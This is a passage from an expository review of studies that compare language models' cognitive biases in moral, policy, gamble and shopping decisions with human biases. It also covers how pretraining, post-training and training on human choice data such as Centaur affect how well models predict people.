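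### Moral dilemmas

Moral questions are a harder test for a model that relies on calculation, because people disagree about what to maximise. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), models responded to realistic dilemmas by either advising people or answering as people would. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The first study compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans.

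The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, as in saving water during a drought. In dilemmas that set harms and benefits against moral rules, they showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that this happened whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so respect for rules can't fully explain it.

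A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", which people did not. To separate this tendency from omission bias, a researcher has to ask each question both ways. For example, a model might answer "no" 80% of the time to "Should I report my colleague?" and 40% of the time to "Should I stay silent?" It would then favour silence in 80% of answers to the first question and 60% of answers to the second. Favouring silence under both wordings is omission bias, but the 20-point difference comes from the preference for "no". A user could therefore get different advice by rewording the same problem.

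Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in a third study, with 491 participants, that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Their fourth study tentatively traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

Some of these answers came from models emulating people, so they are also predictions about people. A model that exaggerates people's preference for inaction makes people look more biased than they are, whereas the models in the gamble experiments made them look too rational. The same model could make both mistakes, depending on the topic.

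### Existing and proposed policies

A preference for inaction resembles status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested language models for this bias in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). In one of their scenarios, an adviser asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. A chatbot opposed the pause when it was a new proposal but opposed repealing it when it was already policy, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026).

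The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, presenting each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. They asked six chatbots all 4,800 questions. On average, the chatbots supported existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34% of the time. ScholarPeer reports that two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of support were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. The two averages alone imply a ratio of about 4.5, from odds of 70 to 30 and 34 to 66. The larger figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares like with like across scenarios and chatbots. Both figures compare odds rather than probabilities, and the chatbots were about twice as likely, not 7.5 times as likely, to support an existing plan.

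Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repealing a policy has drawbacks and its adoption may be evidence in its favour. The chatbots' general preference for "no" might also contribute, depending on how the questions were worded. In both versions of the turbine question, "no" keeps things as they are. But the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes the models as answering whether to proceed with a plan. If they said "yes" to 70% of existing plans when asked that way, a preference for "no" can't be the explanation.

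The bias was also far from universal, with no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating. The chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where such cars are common, than to users in Canada. In both countries, they recommended electric cars less often than people were buying them.

### When models are more or less biased than people

Whether a model is more or less biased than people seems to depend largely on whether it can work out the answer. When a gamble comes with exact odds, a reasoning model can avoid loss aversion and distorted probabilities by calculating, which people usually don't try to do. No formula decides whether to break a promise or repeal a rule, so a model's habits have more influence on those choices. Some of these habits exaggerate human ones, such as the preference for inaction. Others have no clear human counterpart, such as answering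 "no" regardless of which choice "no" stands for.

The kind of model matters most for questions that a model can answer by calculation. Conversational and reasoning models differed greatly on gambles, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still sensitive to framing when they gave advice. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in support for policies, according to ScholarPeer.

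A less biased model isn't always a better adviser. Dentella and colleagues argue that a bias can be an error in one setting and a useful adaptation in another, so removing it requires judging which outcomes are desirable. A doctor may stress survival over mortality because she knows the alternatives are worse, and a patient who responds to her emphasis is using real information. A model that ignored such cues would be more consistent, but it could miss what the doctor meant.

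## Whether human and machine biases have the same causes

A language model can show the same bias as people but from a different cause. Two studies that looked beyond average choices found that models produced human-like results in ways that people apparently do not. Some of the models' biases come from copying behaviour described in a prompt, and others seem to start in the first stage of training. Limited computation, a leading explanation of human bias, fits the models' choices between gambles better than their other choices.

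Whether human and machine biases have the same causes matters most in situations that nobody has tested. If models and people decide in the same way, a close match in familiar situations is a good reason to expect one in new situations, but if only their answers match, the model's predictions may fail when circumstances change. Researchers also disagree about whether Centaur, a language model trained on people's recorded choices, decides in the same way people do.

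### The same averages from different habits

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose between the same two options 100 times without knowing the odds, and saw what both options had paid after each choice. In one task, the safe option always paid 0. The risky option had a 90% chance of paying 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10, so its expected value was −0.1.

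People took the risky option 71% of the time. The models took it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the researchers presented past rounds. Both groups acted as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. People often do this when they learn odds from experience, whereas they usually give rare outcomes too much weight when the odds are stated.

The models and people chose very differently from round to round. Across four tasks, the models chose the option that had just paid more 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. In the task above, the risky option pays more in nine rounds out of ten, so this habit alone can produce a strong preference for it. After a loss of 10, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then mostly went back to it. People were most willing to take the risk three rounds after the loss, then slowly became more cautious,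 as if another loss were due.

A researcher who used these models to simulate investors might get the average amount of risk-taking about right. But the simulated investors would pull out of the market after a crash and return almost immediately, and the researcher wouldn't see this error in the averages.

### How shoppers weigh price and quality

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tests the steps of a theory of human choice in 12 language models. The theory comes from *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026). In this theory, a person first decides what kind of problem she faces by comparing it with kinds she has met before, and this category then directs her attention. For example, a shopper who sees jam in a standard jar on a supermarket shelf treats it as a staple and thinks about the price, but if she sees the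 same jam in a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board, she treats it as a pleasure and thinks about the quality. Experience also matters, so a shopper who used to be poor is more likely to notice the price than another shopper who now has the same income and tastes.

Sun and colleagues write the value of a product as

value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

Here α_Q and α_P are the weights the shopper puts on quality and price. A setting that suggests indulgence should raise α_Q relative to α_P.

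Suppose a standard jam costs $4 and has a quality of 50, while a fancy one costs $8 and has a quality of 70. On a routine trip, a shopper gives quality a weight of 0.1 and price a weight of 0.6. The fancy jam's advantage is 0.1 × 20 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4, so she buys the standard one. In a farm shop, her weights change to 0.15 for quality and 0.4 for price, so the advantage becomes 1.4 and she buys the fancy one.

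Her neighbour makes the same two choices at the original price, so nobody could tell the two shoppers apart from those choices. His weights don't change, but the farm shop adds 1.8 to the value he sees in anything fancy. If the fancy jam's price rises to $11, she still buys it in the farm shop because it keeps an advantage of 0.2 for her, but he does not, because its advantage for him has fallen to −0.4.

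To look for such differences, Sun and colleagues created 100 products, each at five levels of price and quality, and asked models to choose between neighbouring levels. Some questions included a cue from consumer research. For example, an indulgent cue described the purchase as a treat after a demanding project, and the matching practical cue called it an ordinary purchase. They then varied the price and quality of the premium product, which brought the dataset to about 140,000 trials.

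The cues moved choices in the expected direction in all 12 models. On average, models chose the premium product more than twice as often with an indulgent cue as with a practical one. The increase was smallest (36%) when the shopper was paying with a gift card instead of a checking account, and largest (248%) when the purchase was a deserved treat.

The weights the models gave to price and quality did not follow the theory nearly as well. Sun and colleagues could measure them in only ten models, because the probabilities behind the answers of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are not available. In 26% of the combinations of model and cue, the indulgent version made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts for people. In 62%, only one of the two sensitivities moved as predicted, and in the other 12% both moved the wrong way. If each sensitivity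 had moved up or down at random, both would have moved as predicted in 25% of cases. When the two sensitivities are counted separately, 57% of the shifts went in the predicted direction.

The models responded systematically to price and quality. Doubling the premium product's relative price reduced how often they chose it by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised this by 44 points. Some evidence also supported the theory's first step, in which context determines the category. Cues had the largest effect on products that were neither clearly practical nor clearly indulgent, and on choices where the model was otherwise undecided. The second result is hard to reconcile with a fixed bonus like the neighbour's. The models seem to put purchases into categories, but the category doesn't reliably change how they weigh price and quality.

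Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from human ones. They relied on the theory and on published human findings instead of putting their questions to a new human sample, so their conclusion depends on the theory being right about people. If real shoppers answering the same questions also shifted only one of the two weights, much of the contrast would disappear.

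Each prompt also asked for advice, ending with "Which option should I choose?", and an adviser has good reason to treat the cues as information about the customer. In one practical cue, the customer wants a replacement "without overpaying", which is a relevant preference. The gift-card cue reveals little about the customer's tastes, and it had the smallest effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring what the user wants. If so, some of the models' sensitivity to context is reasonable and has a different cause from a change in a shopper's own attention.

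### Copying what people are said to do

Models may be biased because they copy the behaviour that people have described in writing. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, copy behaviour described in a prompt. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that one Tenit was worth the same as one Tana. Some prompts added that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices are no evidence that people liked Tenits more, because the larger amount was worth more.

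The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with an even chance of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency people had chosen. The effect was about as large as in a separate study where people had shown a real preference by taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. Every explanation from GPT-4o included the inference that people liked the chosen currency better.

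This is an error in inferring preferences, but the prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which suggests a preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih had no human participants, so their results don't show whether people would also have inferred a preference from that wording.

In another study, they showed the models the abstract of one of three scientific papers about loss aversion. The papers reported average coefficients of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally. The models then accepted or rejected coin-toss bets with a possible gain of $6 and various possible losses. The models' own loss aversion rose with the figure in the paper:

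| Paper shown | GPT-4o's coefficient | Qwen2.5-72B's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reported 1.96 in people | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Reported 1.07 in people | 1.04 | 1.05 |

When GPT-4o read the full papers instead of the abstracts, its coefficients for these two were 1.52 and 1.08. The quality of the evidence also had no effect on the models. In a test with invented results, an experiment on 43 people influenced them about as much as one on 10,583.

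This is partly because the researchers told the models to answer using "only" the information provided, so copying the paper was close to what they had asked for. Reading a paper in a prompt is also different from learning from it in training. GPT-4o's loss aversion coefficient was only 1.09 when it saw no paper, although its training text almost certainly included many accounts of strong loss aversion. If models simply absorbed the biases they read about, the coefficient should have been much higher. Copying therefore explains the biases a model picks up from a prompt better than the ones it starts with.

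### Pretraining or later tuning

A model's biases could come from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, or from later tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two by swapping tuning data between models. They trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated this three times with different random settings to see how much the results varied by chance.

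They scored every resulting model on 32 biases by comparing its answers with and without a detail known to sway people. In the test for anchoring, for example, a model chose what percentage of a budget to allocate. Some prompts first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%, and a model with the bias would choose a higher percentage after that question than without it.

Models with the same base model had more similar bias scores than models trained on the same instruction data, which is not what we would expect if the instruction data caused the biases. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when a grouping separates models more cleanly. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for grouping at random. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned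 showed the same pattern.

Three of the same researchers had earlier found that tuning makes biases stronger. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured the certainty effect, the attraction of a sure gain that Kahneman and Tversky had demonstrated with the sure 3,000. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00, and a version trained on instructions and human feedback scored 0.67.

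The two results are compatible if pretraining gives a model a tendency that appears only after tuning has taught the model to answer questions. In the swapping experiment, most models built on T5 showed the certainty effect and most built on OLMo showed its opposite, regardless of which instructions they were tuned on.

The evidence for pretraining is fairly weak, however. A silhouette score of 0.104 means the two groups overlap a great deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so the difference between them may not come from their pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues tuned the models by training only a relatively small number of added parameters, which may have preserved more of the base model's behavior than full training would.

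Tuning adds biases of its own. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed Olmo-3-7B through its training and found that one class of biases stayed near its pretrained level while another kept growing. The total share of bias rose from 35.8% after the first stage of tuning to 51.5% after the last. The habit of answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found probably also comes from chatbot training. People did not share that habit, so the models are unlikely to have copied it from them.

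### Regularities in text and numbers

A language model could pick up a bias in pretraining from statistical patterns that have nothing to do with decisions, as well as from descriptions of biased people. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) tested this with a tiny model trained on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, with no text or data on human choices. The numbers in these equations appeared about as often as they do in everyday life, where probabilities near 0% and 100% are more common than middling ones, and small amounts of money are more common than large ones.

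The researchers extracted the model's internal representations of gambles and fitted a formula that used those representations to predict people's choices. On the choices13k problems without feedback, the formula explained 71% of the variation in human choices, compared with 52% for prospect theory and 32% for expected value.

The representations also had distortions similar to people's. The curve for probabilities had a γ of 0.58, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices between gains. The curve for money implied a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.4, well below their estimate of 2.25. So a model can acquire distortions like those in prospect theory without being trained on anything about people.

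It is less clear that the everyday frequencies were responsible for the predictions. A version trained on evenly spread numbers explained 69% of the variation, almost as much, although its curves looked less human. The formula also learned from the human choices and could fit them far more flexibly than prospect theory.

Information inside a model also doesn't always affect its choices. Llama-3-70B's choices explained only 14% of the variation in people's choices, while a formula fitted to its internal representations of the same problems explained 66%. Statistical regularities are therefore a plausible source of human-like information in a model, but this experiment doesn't show that they cause the biases in its answers.

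### Limits of computation

Limited computation is the cause that human and machine biases are most likely to share. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may depart from expected value mainly because they make errors in calculating it. In Lieder and Griffiths's account of resource rationality, biases arise because people give up some accuracy to save time and effort. If models' biases have a similar cause, larger models and longer reasoning should reduce them.

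Reasoning seems to help with gambles that have stated odds, as Ge and colleagues and Tak and colleagues found. But on Sun and colleagues' shopping questions, step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect of the cues in any of the four Qwen 3 models tested, and it significantly increased the effect in two. Model size had no consistent effect, and the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive to the cues as the smallest. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but had no similar advantage on other biases.

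No calculation can settle how much a stranger values better jam, just as none can settle a moral dilemma. A more capable model may also be better at noticing a cue and working out what the customer wants. Computational limits are therefore still a good explanation for some errors with gambles, but not for sensitivity to context in general.

Human biases can also change when people have other things on their minds. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that models told to act like people mostly failed to reproduce this effect of mental load on bias. This is what one would expect if the models had learned the results of human shortcuts without the limits that lead people to use them.

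### Looking inside the model

Because different processes can produce the same answers, some researchers look for the causes of bias in a model's internal activity. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it, and found patterns of activity that distinguished the two. Altering these patterns in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reduced biased answers by 26–32%. This is good evidence that the patterns influence the models' answers. But the prompts stated whether to trust the shortcut, so the patterns may partly represent that instruction rather than the bias itself.

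Even a full account of the model would not show whether human and machine biases have the same causes, because the causes of many human biases are also in dispute. Zhu and colleagues suspect errors in calculation, while Bordalo and colleagues propose that people pay too little attention to the stated probability and drift towards treating all outcomes as equally likely. In Bordalo and colleagues' formula, a 5% chance feels like 19% when the attention weight is 0.5, where 1 is full attention.

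## Comparing the same model before and after further training

Post-training makes language models slightly worse at predicting what people did in psychology experiments, and clearly worse at predicting their decisions in games with several rounds. It may improve predictions about one-off choices, including choices between gambles. Training a model on people's recorded decisions improves its predictions, sometimes considerably. The best-known example is Centaur, although researchers dispute what we can infer from its success about how people think.

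### How the comparison works

Some developers publish both a base model and its post-trained version. Researchers can test both on the same records of human decisions, with post-training as the main difference between them.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can compare the two versions without having either answer a question. The researcher shows each version the transcript of an experiment up to the moment when a participant responded, and reads off the probability of the actual response. In one such transcript, a participant judges whether strings of letters are English words, and presses the key for "not a word" on seeing "seaplane". A model that represents people well should give this mistake a non-negligible probability.

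This method suits base models, which often don't answer questions reliably. It also produces probabilities instead of single choices, so it avoids the all-or-nothing predictions that inflated the errors in Liu and colleagues' gamble experiment. But a reasoning model scored this way doesn't write out its reasoning, so the results describe its immediate expectations, which may differ from the answer it would reach after working through the problem.

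### Small losses across many experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts containing about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. The experiments cover gambles, economic games, learning from rewards, moral dilemmas, memory and language, among other topics. Each transcript records one person's whole session, including the instructions and what the person saw.

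The researchers tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families on participants they had set aside for testing. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. To compare two versions of a model, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation. They calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results.

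| Type of post-training | Average loss of fit (d) |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Processing images | 0.07 |

All three values of d are below 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect. But the difference was consistent, with the base model doing better in almost every direct comparison. The main results don't use the chat format that the post-trained models normally use, but putting the transcripts into that format made those models' predictions worse, so the prompt format doesn't explain the difference.

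The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average d was 0.02 in version 2, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5. The wider gap means that post-training removes more of what the base model had learned. New assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than old ones did, because the base models improved over the same period. The trend comes from a single developer, whose methods may not be typical.

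Post-training reduced the fit in every domain, and most in language tasks and reasoning problems. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture the mental shortcuts people use in reasoning, and that training for correct answers overwrites them. This would explain why the fit fell slightly more for models trained to reason than for models trained to follow instructions, but they did not test the explanation directly.

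### Overconfidence or wrong predictions

A simpler explanation is that post-trained models are more deterministic, putting nearly all the probability on one response. Suppose 65% of people choose option A in one kind of problem. A base model that gives A a 65% probability has an average log-likelihood of −0.65. If post-training raises that probability to 95%, the average falls to −1.08, even though the model still favours the same option.

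Accuracy can separate the two possibilities. Both versions in this example assign A the higher probability, so both are right 65% of the time. If post-training only made models more confident, their accuracy should have stayed the same. Binz and colleagues found that, in experiments with a fixed set of responses, the post-trained models were also less accurate. Post-training must therefore sometimes change which response a model considers most likely.

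Confidence therefore can't be the only cause of the loss, but its share is unknown. It could be large, since lopsided predictions accounted for most of the error in the gamble experiment. Researchers could measure it by rescaling both versions' probabilities to the best level of confidence before comparing them. If most of the gap disappeared, this simple rescaling would recover most of what was lost in post-training.

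### Personal details

Many researchers try to make a model more human-like by giving it a persona, a description of the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues tested whether this helps predict individuals' behavior. Before each transcript, they added a short interview in which the participant stated facts such as age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores.

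The details made almost no difference. Across the base and instruction-tuned models, their effect ranged from a slight loss (d = −0.02) to a slight gain (d = 0.02). The result was the same in experiments on development, where behaviour is known to change with age. Liu and colleagues likewise found that age and sex barely changed GPT-4o's predictions about gambles.

The transcripts may have made the personal details mostly redundant. As a session goes on, the transcript includes more of the participant's earlier choices, and ten risky choices are probably a better guide to someone's attitude to risk than her age is. A persona might help more in predicting a person's first decision. It might also bring the average of many simulated answers closer to a population's average without improving the prediction for any one person.

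### Repeated games

The losses were much larger in games where people respond to what another player has done. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of game. A model "won" a comparison if its probabilities correlated more strongly with the decisions than the other model's.

| Game | What the participant decided | Decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
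|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed division of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy a product on a seller's recommendation | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or trade with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | Whether to cooperate, or which of two options to coordinate on | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

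Base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22. These cover only about half of the 480 possible comparisons, because the researchers excluded pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers or both predicted people poorly. The exclusions made the result look more one-sided, but base models still won by 380 to 100 without them.

Counting wins shows only which version predicted better, and both could still predict poorly. In bargaining, the correlation was 0.39 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and −0.27 for the post-trained version. The post-trained model thus tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused than when they accepted. But no base model reached 0.5 in this game. Even a perfect forecaster would fall well short of 1, because each prediction is compared with one person's yes or no, and people are partly unpredictable.

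The standard prompt put the model in the participant's place, so a post-trained model could have been choosing for itself instead of predicting a person. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tried a prompt that asked the models to predict what a participant had decided. In bargaining and negotiation, base models did better than post-trained ones in 105 of 108 comparisons with this prompt and 101 of 106 with the standard one. The standard prompt's ambiguity about whose choice to give evidently does not explain the post-trained models' poor results.

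The advantage of base models depended on how much of the game had already been played. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won by 61 to 32. From the second round onwards, base models won by 82 to 4. Negotiation and persuasion showed a similar pattern, although the post-trained models' first-round lead in those games was small enough to be due to chance.

Shapira and colleagues propose that post-training gives models a normative bias, so that they predict people will behave as people think they should. In the first round, most people respond according to whether an offer looks fair. Later, a player may refuse a reasonable offer in order to punish an opponent for an earlier insult. Raters who judge a model's answers are unlikely to reward such spite, so a model trained on their ratings may predict it too rarely. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not separate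 the effect of retaliation from the effects of other things that change during a game, such as the length of the record the model has to use.

The participants' opponents were language models or strategies derived from one. Most participants did not know this, and the rest knew only that their opponent might be artificial. The results could differ somewhat for games between people.

### One-off games and lotteries

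Post-trained models predicted people's choices better than base models did when there were no earlier rounds to go on. In 2,416 games that people played only once, with two options for each player, the post-trained models beat the base models by 57 to 14. Their predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, which had a correlation of 0.62 with what people chose. In simple games like these, assuming that people will play the equilibrium is a fairly good way to predict their choices.

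For these games, however, the study's table of individual pairs lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for both kinds of model, which are too low to pass the study's own test for inclusion. They are also hard to explain if the predictions follow an equilibrium that people tend to follow too. The table may contain an error or report a different measure from the one in the text. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the ratio of 4.1 to 1 is weaker evidence than the results for repeated games.

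Post-trained models beat the same models before post-training by 62 to 28 (2.2 to 1) on Marantz and Plonsky's collection of lotteries described in words. This appears to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose post-trained models predicted that people would follow expected value far more often than they do. If post-training makes a model overestimate people's rationality, it should worsen the model's predictions about gambles.

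The excess rationality in Liu and colleagues' experiment appeared only after the models had reasoned step by step. Shapira and colleagues read the models' probabilities without letting them write anything, so their lottery result is comparable only with the immediate answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The descriptions also gave no exact odds, which made it harder to calculate an expected value even implicitly.

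The two studies also make different accuracy comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared post-trained models with people, and tested no base models. A post-trained model can be more accurate than its base version and still overestimate how rational people are, because the base version may be worse for another reason. The correlation for Gemma 2 9B, for instance, rose from 0.25 before post-training to 0.67 after it. Such a large increase may mean that the base model had trouble understanding the lottery question. A model can also have the higher correlation while greatly exaggerating the size of majorities.

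The effect of post-training also differed between model families. Among the 32 pairs of Qwen models, the base version had the higher correlation in 21, the post-trained version in eight, and three were tied to two decimal places. For Qwen2-72B, post-training lowered the correlation from 0.81 to 0.72. In most other families, post-training helped with lotteries.

Shapira and colleagues explain the lottery result by saying that people follow rational theory more closely when choosing between lotteries. But they did not compare those choices with expected value, and in choices13k the majority chose the gamble with the lower expected value in about a quarter of the problems. The explanation is therefore more convincing for one-off games, where they measured how closely people followed the theory.

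The Psych-201 results raise a further difficulty, because post-training reduced the fit in every domain and several of the experiments involved risky choices. The two studies may be compatible if post-training mainly weakens a model's ability to use a record of someone's behaviour. A Psych-201 transcript contains the same person's earlier choices, and the later rounds of a game contain the players' earlier moves, but each lottery stood alone. The different measures might also explain the conflict, since only log-likelihood penalises overconfidence. Testing the same pairs of models on numerical gambles, with and without reasoning and with both measures, would help decide between these explanations.

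### Why learning from ratings changes the predictions

It might seem that training a model on people's preferences between answers should make it more human, but what people like to read can differ from what they would write. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show mathematically why the difference matters. In an idealised form, preference training changes the probability of each response like this:

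new probability ∝ original probability × exp(λ × r)

Here r is how much raters like the response, and λ is how strongly the training follows their preferences. Suppose 40% of people would accept a certain unfair offer, and a base model predicts this exactly. Raters prefer the accommodating response, so accepting has an r of 1 and refusing has an r of 0. With λ at 1, the model's probability of acceptance rises from 40% to 64%. The model now predicts that most people would accept the offer, when most would refuse it, even though the raters were honest and the training worked as intended.

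If a model already matches human behaviour, training it to prefer some responses over others will make the match worse. Preference training could improve an inaccurate model, but it would produce an exact match only if raters favoured each response in proportion to how much the model underestimates how often people give it. Yuan and colleagues looked for this pattern in three collections of human preferences and found no consistent evidence of it.

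A further test of the idea used answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and Stack Exchange, with one Qwen model and one Llama model. Giving popular answers more weight in training lowered the probability that the models gave to other human answers, compared with weighting every answer equally. Favouring unpopular answers also lowered it, as did shuffling the weights at random in all 40 trials. The drop therefore came from weighting the answers unequally, regardless of which ones got more weight.

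The same study compared three ways of making a post-trained model's answers more human. Prompting the model to write like an ordinary user of the website shortened its answers but recovered only part of the variety found among real users. Training the model to prefer human answers to its own had mixed results. Training it directly on the human answers, all weighted equally, worked best. This brought the length and variety of its answers closer to people's, even on the website left out of the training. A program that could distinguish the original models' answers from human ones almost perfectly was much less accurate on answers produced after this training.

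These results support Liu and colleagues' suggestion that learning from what people write would make models more like people than learning from ratings would. But the evidence is about forum answers, and a model can learn to write short, varied answers without learning anything about how people treat a 5% risk.

### Centaur and training on human choices

The obvious way to improve a model's predictions of human decisions is to train it on human decisions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments.

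The researchers added a small set of new parameters to the model, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and adjusted only these. They counted the model's errors only on the participants' responses, so that it learned to predict choices and not to write instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

The table shows the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The specialised models are theories psychologists developed for particular tasks, including a version of prospect theory.

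| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling game with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The scores in the first row mean that Centaur typically gave a participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. However, it had the advantage that it could adjust to each participant by reading their earlier choices, whereas each specialised model used one set of parameters for all participants.

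The model also behaved plausibly when it had to continue from its own choices instead of a real person's. In a game with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did and explored the less familiar machine about as often. In another test, it predicted the moves of people and of an artificial player in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about the people but only 35% about the artificial player. Human participants had also predicted the artificial player less accurately.

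Good results on published experiments could come from memory, since Llama's training text may have included those experiments. *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, found no signs that the original model had memorised the transcripts. The Psych-201 study later ran a stricter test, using tasks outside Centaur's training data. Centaur's predictions on these tasks were better than the original model's by an average d of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. The size of the gain is uncertain, but the estimate is about twice the typical loss from turning a base model into an assistant. Binz and colleagues conclude that post-training can improve a model of human behaviour if developers choose the right training goal.

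### Prediction without explanation

Many psychologists object to treating Centaur as a model of the mind. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that it has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experimenter makes simple changes to a task or gives absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that in their tests, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. The researchers add that even a model that passed such tests might teach psychologists little, because it could predict behavior correctly without explaining it.

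Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop the point about explanation in *Not Even Wrong*. They value the data collected for Centaur, but argue that a theory of the mind has to rule out some kinds of behaviour. Any serious theory rules out people remembering long lists of words better than short ones, for example. The method used to make Centaur could train a model to reproduce that pattern as easily as the real one, if someone supplied the data. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial player doesn't answer this objection, because it shows only what the finished model had learned, not what the method could have taught it.

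Orr and colleagues also note that Centaur reads a written version of each experiment, while many participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly. Nobody has given people the written versions to check whether they choose as the original participants did.

Binz and colleagues (2025), who developed Centaur, see it partly as a tool for finding better explanations. In one example, participants chose between two products after seeing which ones each of four experts of varying reliability recommended. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the recommendations and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than earlier theories, but not nearly as well as Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, in which people had picked the product with fewer recommendations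 because a more reliable expert had endorsed it. A new formula that weighs both the number of recommendations and the experts' reliability matched Centaur's accuracy, and psychologists can read and test it.

This is a good reply to the claim that prediction is useless for explanation, though the explanation here came from the formula, not from Centaur. Advisers and simulated participants may not need an explanation if the predictions hold in new situations, but whether they hold depends on which information the model uses.

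### Does Centaur use shortcuts?

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of responses. They removed information from the transcripts of the four tasks on which it had done best. Without any instructions, Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. With only the sequence of choices, it did so in two. It also beat the specialised models when given a false instruction to answer "J" every time.

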